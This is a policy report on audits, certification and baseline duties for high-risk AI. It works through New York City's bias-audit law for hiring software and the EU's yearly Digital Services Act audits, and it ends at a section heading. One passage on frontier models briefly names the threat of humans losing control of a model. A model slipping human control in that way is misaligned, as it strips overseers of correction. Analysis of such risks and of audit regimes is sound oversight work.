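# Audits, certification and baseline requirements for high-risk AI: holding companies to account

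## What audits, certificates and baseline requirements are

In an AI audit, an outside body checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against criteria fixed beforehand and reports what it found. Accountants have long audited company books, laboratories have tested household appliances and aviation authorities have examined aircraft designs, because the people who depend on these things cannot check them alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains. They also point out that such scrutiny has often come late: approval of new medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people.

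The vocabulary is still unsettled, so a company can call almost any test an audit. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications.

### One hospital, six terms

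Suppose a hospital wants to buy triage software, which reads the notes on patients arriving in the emergency department and ranks them by urgency. The hospital fears that the software will put a patient with a heart attack near the bottom of the list.

A *baseline requirement* is a minimum legal duty that every covered company must meet, whether or not anyone checks. For example, the law might require every seller of triage software to log each ranking and to measure, before the sale, how often the program ranks a critically ill patient as non-urgent.

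An *evaluation* is a measurement or analysis of a system or of the organization that runs it. For example, a university team might run the program on 10,000 old patient records and find that it misses 2 percent of the critical cases. The team cannot tell from this result alone whether a 2 percent miss rate is good enough. Brundage and colleagues use a separate word, *verification*, for confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the vendor had advertised a miss rate of 1 percent, the university's result would be evidence against that claim.

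In a *third-party audit*, an outside auditor checks the evidence against the legal requirement and reports whether the vendor met it. The auditor repeats the vendor's test or inspects how the vendor ran it, reads the logs, and talks to the engineers. A program with a very high test score can still fail the audit if the vendor kept no logs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, also allows for internal audits, which a company carries out on itself. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for a US Commerce Department agency under the Biden administration, reserves the word for independent evaluations. Goodman's usage is safer for the hospital, because a vendor's audit of itself adds little to the vendor's own sales claims.

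If the findings are good, an outside body may then issue a *certification*, a formal statement that a product, system or organization meets a named standard. Unlike an audit report, a certificate cannot contain bad news. It is attractive because the hospital's purchasing manager can read it in a minute, but its value depends on the standard and the scope. A certificate for the vendor's management procedures provides little information about missed heart attacks. ISO/IEC add that a certification is not in itself a legal guarantee, and that the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirements.

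*Accreditation* is a formal finding by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) noted that people could already get certificates of skill in checking AI systems, but that no UKAS-accredited organization issued any of them.

*Licensing of auditors* means that only bodies a government has approved may carry out a required audit, and the government can withdraw its approval. An unlicensed auditor's report does not satisfy the law, however careful it is. This is stricter than voluntary accreditation, under which an unaccredited auditor can still sell its report to any hospital that trusts it.

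In European product law, a conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Sometimes the maker does the assessment, and sometimes a notified body does. A notified body is an organization that an EU member state has designated for this work, which makes it similar to a licensed auditor.

### Who does the checking

ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A vendor that tests its own triage software is doing a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. A hospital that tests the software is doing a second-party assessment, because it has an interest in using the product. A third-party assessor is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the product. A consultant whom the vendor hires and controls is still doing a first-party assessment. A regulator protecting consumers counts as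 a second party because it represents the users.

The vendor knows its software best and can fix what it finds straight away. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, accept that internal audits have these merits but note that outsiders do not find such audits credible and that companies rarely share the results. The hospital has good reason to be strict, and it has the right patients to test on. But it probably lacks the specialists, and if each hospital did its own full assessment, they would all repeat work that a third party could do once for everybody.

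It is harder to judge whether people should believe the third party. ISO/IEC distinguish independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An auditor can be entirely free of the vendor's control and still hope the vendor will hire it again next year. This conflict of interest is built into the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor.

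### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In European law, "high-risk" mostly refers to what a system is for. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists sensitive uses such as hiring, biometrics and emergency patient triage, so it covers the hospital's software. Technical power doesn't matter, so the list includes a simple program that filters job applications but not a far more capable one that writes advertising copy. The people at risk are usually identifiable, such as a rejected applicant or a patient left waiting.

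In debates about the largest AI developers, "high-risk AI" refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and to the possibility that one of them contributes to a catastrophe. Someone might use such a model to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or humans might lose control of the model itself. Definitions of the frontier differ. US state laws include models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk. A computing threshold is easier to write into a statute, but it can become a poor measure of risk over time.

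The two kinds of risk call for different audits. An auditor of hiring software can compare how the program treats different groups of applicants. For a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its defenses against theft, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They also think that if the triage software runs on a frontier model, an audit of the triage vendor is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

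### The five links of an audit regime

Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation contributes to consequences such as regulation, legal liability and market pressure. For a working audit regime, it helps to divide the chain further into a testable requirement, a competent and independent auditor, access to evidence, a reported conclusion and a consequence.

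If a rule requires only that triage software be "safe", the auditor has to invent a test, which the vendor can then dispute. An auditor can fail the software against a specific limit, for example that it rank no more than one critically ill patient in 100 as non-urgent on the records of the hospital buying it. Auditing a company against its own promises does not help if the promises are empty. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could confirm without making anyone safer.

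The UK government reported that firms checking AI systems struggled to find staff who combined knowledge of machine learning, law and standards. It also cited an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm. An incompetent auditor may be worse than none, because the hospital trusts the report and becomes less careful. A competent auditor who is afraid of losing the client can have the same effect.

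Auditors also need evidence, which they cannot always get. The UK government found that companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know how much they can safely share. Sometimes the information was never recorded. Verma and colleagues describe developers who treat documentation as an optional chore, and incomplete records and missing logs leave an auditor unable to reconstruct what a system did. Partial access also steers auditors toward whatever is easy to test. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 percent of the measures used for responsible AI examined the model alone and only 3 percent examined the full system. In the hospital, the model might rank every test record correctly while the link to the patient database garbles the data it receives, and an auditor who saw only the model would pass a dangerous product.

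An audit's conclusion has to reach people who can use it, with enough detail to show what it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its scope, its reasoning, the conditions under which the finding holds, and its level on a four-step scale of confidence. The public could get a redacted version, while directors and in some cases regulators read the full one. If the vendor controls publication, the hospital may see only the favorable parts. Even an honest report can mislead readers who expect too much from it. The public has long taken a clean financial audit as proof that there was no fraud, which is more than the auditors undertook to show.

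Finally, somebody has to act on what the auditor finds. Goodman quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that assessments "are themselves not a form of accountability". A regulator can fine the vendor, a certifier can withdraw the certificate, an injured patient can sue, or the hospital can buy a different product. If none of them does, the vendor has little reason to fix the problems. Careless auditors need to face consequences too, or vendors will pick the cheapest and most agreeable auditor.

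The other links can still be useful when one is weak. Brundage and colleagues grant, for instance, that outsiders with only public access still learn useful things. But strength elsewhere cannot make up for a missing link. Even an excellent auditor with full access protects no patients if nobody acts on the report.

### What audits cost, and the usual remedies

Specific costs underlie the often vague complaint that audits stifle innovation. Much of the price of an audit is fixed, because a company has to write the documents, keep the records and answer the auditor's questions whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. A $1 million audit takes 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

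Financial auditing provides real figures on audit costs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the auditing of listed US companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, found that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, Fox News reported. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found at the same time that the costs had pushed more small companies to leave the stock market. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) shows that large companies still have higher costs and small ones a heavier burden, though exemptions seem to have given the small ones some relief. In June 2025 Soyoung Ho, a financial journalist, reported a claim by Representative Ann Wagner that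 one provision, Section 404(b), can cost a company more than $1 million a year. Wagner was arguing against the provision, so that figure is better read as a high case than as a typical one. These figures aren't prices for AI audits, but the costs of AI audits would probably also weigh more heavily on small companies.

Mandatory assessments can also cause delays, because a law can require them before there are enough people to do them or before the technical standards are written. European Union legislators conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that late standards and late national arrangements for assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Security certification gives an idea of how long companies might wait. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security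 of computer products, took six months to a year on average. A large vendor can wait that long, but a start-up with eight months of cash could run out of money before its product is approved.

Criteria and findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If the triage vendor installs a new model in March, a certificate from January describes a program that the hospital no longer runs. The UK government says that certifying methods of assessment too early may suggest that experts agree when they do not. A vendor with a better way of catching errors could then have to pay to maintain the old way to keep its certificate.

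Brundage and colleagues see a benefit to innovation as well, since cautious buyers and insurers may accept a product more readily once a trusted outsider has examined it. This is plausible, but they argue for it and do not measure it. They also want wide participation, because otherwise the careful developers pay for audits and their rivals save the money. That sits awkwardly with exemptions, which are among the usual remedies:

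- Size thresholds excuse small firms from some duties or give them a simpler version.
- Self-assessment lets the makers of lower-risk systems check their own work.
- Supervised test environments, or regulatory sandboxes, let a firm try out a new system under a regulator's eye.
- Recognition of an equivalent law saves a firm from proving the same thing twice.

The European Union used several of these in its 2026 amendments, among them simpler quality-management rules for all small and medium-sized firms. But a firm's size is a poor guide to danger, because triage software from a company of five can misrank a patient as badly as software from a company of 50,000.

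The answers to six questions show how a regime deals with these problems. What must the company do? Who may audit it? Who picks the auditor, and who pays? What may the auditor see? What happens if an audit is bad or never takes place? What does the regime cost developers?

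## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require outside audits of the software that private employers use to choose whom to hire and promote. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires tests only for bias by sex and race. It applies only to employers and employment agencies, mainly because most of the companies that build the software are outside the city's jurisdiction. The EU AI Act, by contrast, also covers the companies that make the software. Two research teams and the state's auditors have since examined how the city's law works in practice, and all found serious faults.

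### What the law requires

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give each applicant a score, category or recommendation, and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace" human judgment. It covers screening at any stage, so having a person make the final choice does not exempt an employer. The law does not cover a program that searches a bank of resumes for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for a specific job.

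The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" in a rule it adopted in 2023. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached in another way. If an employer gives 40 percent of the weight to a software score, 30 percent to a manager's reading of the resume and 30 percent to an interview, the law applies because the score is the heaviest criterion. If the employer merges the resume and the interview into a single human rating worth 60 percent, the law no longer applies, even though the software score still has a weight of 40 percent.

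An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data and the figures for each group. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

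Almost anyone can be the auditor except people who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The only other requirement is that the auditor be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor (the auditee-pays model), and the rule does not mention the audit fee or the hope of a repeat contract as a threat to independence.

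The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify an applicant.

### The impact ratio

The audit centers on one number, which auditors calculate for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The department's rule includes a worked example. A program screens resumes from 1,390 men and picks 667 of them, a selection rate of 48 percent. It picks 555 of 1,181 women, or 47 percent. Men are the most selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 47 ÷ 48, or 0.98. The auditor then repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. Here the program picks 52.2 percent of white men and 42.0 percent of Black men, which gives Black men a ratio of 0.81.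 A tool can therefore select men and women at nearly equal rates while its rates for smaller groups differ much more.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. The ratio alone does not establish whether a tool discriminates. The New York City Council did not adopt this threshold or any other. In the department's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

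For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide disparities among the highest scorers, who are often the ones that get interviews. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers could still interview only men.

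A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the resume example, the program picks 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more pick would raise it to 0.90. The department therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they explain why and report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it allows auditors to omit ratios for the groups the public already knows least about.

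The audits also have gaps unrelated to sample size. They need not cover age or disability. Several employers may share one audit based on their pooled data, so a good average can hide a bad result at one company. The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in any large sample. Before the rule was final, one submission in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argued that no one can judge bias without asking whether the scores are valid.

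### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students check how many employers had complied. The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They added leading internship providers and companies found in an earlier search for audits, dropped businesses far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per company searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might.

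They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leans toward professional jobs, and including companies from the earlier search probably raised the count. The sample also covers only the law's first months, and more employers have published audits since.

The other 373 employers may or may not have been breaking the law. Some may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that their tool is not covered. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Some may have sent their notices by email, or posted everything on a web page that the students missed. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues named this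 situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The audits that employers published show good results, perhaps better than is typical of the tools on the market. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, though employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios under the 2 percent exception. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who do these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, some of them said that many or even most tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before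 the students started their search. This evidence fits well with the explanation that companies bury bad results, but doesn't prove it. The employer that took down its report, for example, may simply have stopped using the tool.

### How an employer opts out unseen

An employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" its managers. If it decides the tool does not, it files no form and need not publish its reasons. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Two companies can therefore use identical software on the same applicant, and only the one that admits to relying on the software's score has to publish an audit.

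This depends more on how a company describes its hiring than on what the software does. A manager may in principle give more weight to her own judgment, but if she reads only the 50 resumes that the software ranked highest out of 2,000, the software has already rejected the other 1,950. The department's guidance suggests that the law should apply here, because screening at any stage counts, but nobody outside the company would know that the question had come up.

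The department narrowed the definition in its final rule of April 2023. ION Analytics reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients of one adviser then dropped their audits because they considered humans sufficiently involved in their decisions. The students in Wright and colleagues' study found one employer that posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Other employers announced that they did not rely *solely* on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

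Employers also have an incentive not to publish an audit. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe $547,500 (365 days at $1,500). That would deter most companies, but only if somebody finds out. Publishing a poor audit is more certain to hurt the employer, because it gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues note that such cases can cost far more than the city's fines. A lawyer who compares the two risks might well advise a client to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

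Wright and colleagues would instead define the tools by what they do. Any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would count, regardless of how the employer said it used the result, and audits would go into one public repository. This would close most of the gap. It would also cover employers who barely look at the score, which would remove one merit of the present rule, that it rewards companies for relying less on software. That merit seems small as long as nobody can check whether companies actually rely less on it.

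### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most thought the law was well-intentioned but badly designed. They complained about the same loophole, and those who knew how the law came about blamed lobbying by AI vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. Auditors profit from a wider law, so their views on its scope deserve somewhat less weight. Their accounts of their own work are more credible, because much of what they admitted reflects badly on audits.

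Auditors struggled to get the data they needed. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to share them. Some auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements between the employer and the vendor. One described having to take a "very hard stance" with a vendor to get the necessary data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper that uses the New York law as a case study, attributes the difficulty to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

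An auditor who has the data can still choose which part of it to use. The department does not limit the time period or region of the data, and asks only that the summary explain the choice. The auditor who had fought the vendor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Many employers do not record applicants' race or sex. The department forbids auditors to guess these from other information, but allows them to use other employers' data or test data instead. Interviewees said that guessing went on anyway, often from people's names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. If women made up 30 percent of the applicants, every selection rate in that audit would be wrong, and readers could not tell this from the impact ratio.

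The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some sold advice on fixing the software along with the audit. Others thought an auditor who gives advice ends up checking their own work, and two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another department do early audits, on the theory that this was independent enough. The final rule clearly disqualifies auditors who work for the employer, but there was no approved list of auditors and no central collection of reports, so a violation would probably have gone unnoticed.

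Several interviewees said that the audit had given their clients a reason to document their systems and to talk about bias for the first time. One client went through something like "the stages of grief", at first insisting that it must have sent the wrong data. These benefits were inside companies, and the interviews gave no sign that applicants had gained from them.

### Objections from employers and vendors

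Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule and found that vendors and hiring platforms generally considered the law too broad and too burdensome. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. A vendor objected that a ten-day notice would slow down hiring in New York. Civil society groups mostly feared instead that companies would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. The department kept those words, as industry had asked.

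The commenter who had raised the question of validity also asked how anyone could audit a new tool, for which no hiring records exist. The final rule addresses this by letting an employer rely on other employers' records or on test data the first time it uses a tool. Shared audits also spread the fixed cost over several employers.

The calculations an audit requires are cheap. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law. The larger costs probably come from collecting usable data, negotiating with the vendor, getting legal advice on scope and risking lawsuits. The daily fines are also hard to predict, because the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

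*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers were avoiding these tools altogether because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Critics of regulation can fairly count this as lost innovation. Whether applicants lost anything is unclear, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who do the work instead.

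### The state checks the city

The city enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. To make a useful one, an applicant has to suspect that software ranked her, that the employer gave the ranking enough weight for the law to apply, and that the audit or notice is missing. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received two complaints about hiring tools over two years. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job when the law passed, and was taking an "education-first approach".

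In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

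The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 companies the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Nobody has tested these findings in a hearing, but such a large gap on the same evidence is hard to explain by differences of opinion. DLA Piper says that the department had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but had used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

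The department took the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. Its review therefore could not have included a company that had quietly decided it was exempt.

The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to enforce it proactively and that the department had rarely tried to. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to start investigations on its own.

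In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, since an agency that gets two complaints and loses most of the calls would see little evidence of violations even if they were widespread. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look into some of them.

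### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget and staff that year. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A new research and analytics division could help the department read audits more critically. It would help less with employers that publish nothing, unless the department also starts looking for violations on its own, which it has refused to do.

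The hiring law's duties had not changed by August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation described them for employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The Council has also been considering a package of new AI bills, which the US Chamber of Commerce opposes. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued for the Chamber that the bills' broad definitions would cover routine software and that businesses cannot estimate the cost of standards that do not exist yet. Experience with the hiring law gives the second objection some support. The department changed the required calculation from the average score to the median while auditors were already preparing, and one auditor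 told Groves and colleagues that this had caused delays and extra work.

A Connecticut law that borrows from New York's takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to notify applicants and employees in writing about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. It does not require a bias audit, the Washington Legal Foundation explains, but courts may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers some reason to test without forcing them to publish the results.

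## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law of 2022, requires the biggest online platforms to hire an outside auditor at least once a year. The European Commission, the Union's executive, designates these platforms by name, so they cannot decide for themselves that the requirement does not apply to them, as employers can under New York City's audit law. The Act is not specifically about AI, but its audits cover some of the most widely used AI, including the recommender systems that choose which videos TikTok and YouTube show next.

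The Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) gives an overview of the list, which includes services of Meta, Google, X, TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. The audited period for a newly designated service begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has a year to finish, so the first audit of ChatGPT should be complete around the end of 2027.

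### What the auditor checks

Article 37 of the Act creates the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the detailed rules. The auditor checks every duty in the Act's third chapter. Some are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. Articles 27 and 38 require a platform to disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems and to offer at least one version that does not profile users. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader, requiring a platform to assess every year the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The auditor also checks any promises the platform made under the Act's voluntary codes of conduct.

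For each duty the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- *Positive* means that the platform complied.
- *Positive with comments* means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- *Negative* means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who cannot reach that level has to explain why.

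The rules entitle auditors to far better access than they have in New York. The platform must give them access to its data, documents, computer systems, test environments and premises, and its staff must answer their questions. The Commission suggests that auditors interview engineers, collect data from the live service and try to defeat the platform's safeguards. But it requires them to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

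A platform that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit.

### Who may be the auditor

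The platform picks and pays the auditor. Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reprints, sets these conditions for the audit firm:

- It has not sold the platform, or any company connected to it, non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it commits not to do so in the 12 months after.
- It has not done these audits for the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years.
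- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has proven expertise in risk management, as well as technical competence and capabilities.
- It has proven objectivity and professional ethics, based in particular on codes of practice or appropriate standards.

The first condition rules out the New York practice of selling advice along with the audit. The Commission counts training, software development and consulting on internal controls as non-audit services when they relate to the audited duties. A firm that audits the platform's accounts, under separate independence rules, may still do this audit.

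The weak point is that each platform chooses its own auditor. No public body licenses these firms, and the platform itself has to check that its auditor meets the conditions. Fees can't depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will win it next year's contract. An auditor can serve for at most ten years, but there is no minimum term, so a platform can replace it after one critical report.

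### Three rounds of reports

The first round covered 19 services, according to Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (November 2024). Three of the Big Four accounting firms did 17 of the 19 audits. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four.

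KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. In 2024, 16 services received a negative overall opinion, one received a positive opinion with comments, and two received no overall opinion. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive one. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because the Commission had so many open investigations. Because nearly every platform receives a negative overall opinion, the public can learn little from one.

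The conclusions on individual duties are more informative:

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this steady improvement, which may be too generous. It audits platforms itself, so it is partly assessing its own work. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so they leave out the duties on which auditors declined to give a conclusion. Some platforms were also new in 2025, and a change of auditor can reduce the number of negative conclusions even if the platform changes nothing, as probably happened at X.

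Wikipedia moved the other way, from being the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025, though it had kept its auditor. Either Wikipedia got worse at complying or the auditor looked harder, and the percentages alone don't show which.

Auditors found the most faults in duties they could check against a record. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people without delay what it decided about content they reported as illegal and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 percent of the reports had a negative conclusion on this provision, up from 15 percent the year before. No report had a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025, whereas between 13 and 25 percent did in 2024, depending on the provision. Temu and the adult site XNXX were each due to publish a first report but had not done so by December 2025.

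*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on December 1, 2026, when platforms had published only part of it. For the second year in a row, FTI found that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. So a platform may keep an auditor that reaches a negative conclusion about it, but two years of such conclusions had not changed Pornhub's policy.

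### X and its two auditors

In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI audited X's compliance with the same systemic-risk duties and published its conclusions in 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes what happened next.

FTI concluded that X had broken Articles 34(2) and 35(1). X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but never produced it. FTI also criticized X for listing its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way of reducing risk. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving them up also created risk.

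These were mostly procedural failures, and X could have fixed them without settling any hard question about free speech. For instance, it could have written the missing assessment and analyzed both effects of the policy. X declined to carry out the recommendations. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would eventually disagree with FTI. The Act allows a platform to refuse if it gives reasons, but X's reasons seem weak, because it could have written the missing assessment whatever the Commission decided later.

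X then replaced FTI with BDO, another accounting firm. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold conclusions, in many cases, on duties that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this guidance. X therefore went from a negative conclusion on its risk duties to no conclusion, and had no new recommendations to answer on the duties in dispute. Albert points out that changing auditors is lawful and that other EU audit rules require it periodically. Among the other services with two rounds of reports, only AliExpress changed auditors. The timing of X's change is still suspicious, and the case shows how a platform can escape an unwelcome finding without breaking the rules on auditor independence.

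KPMG found that BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though BDO had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. The Commission's rules allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative.

### When auditors decline to conclude

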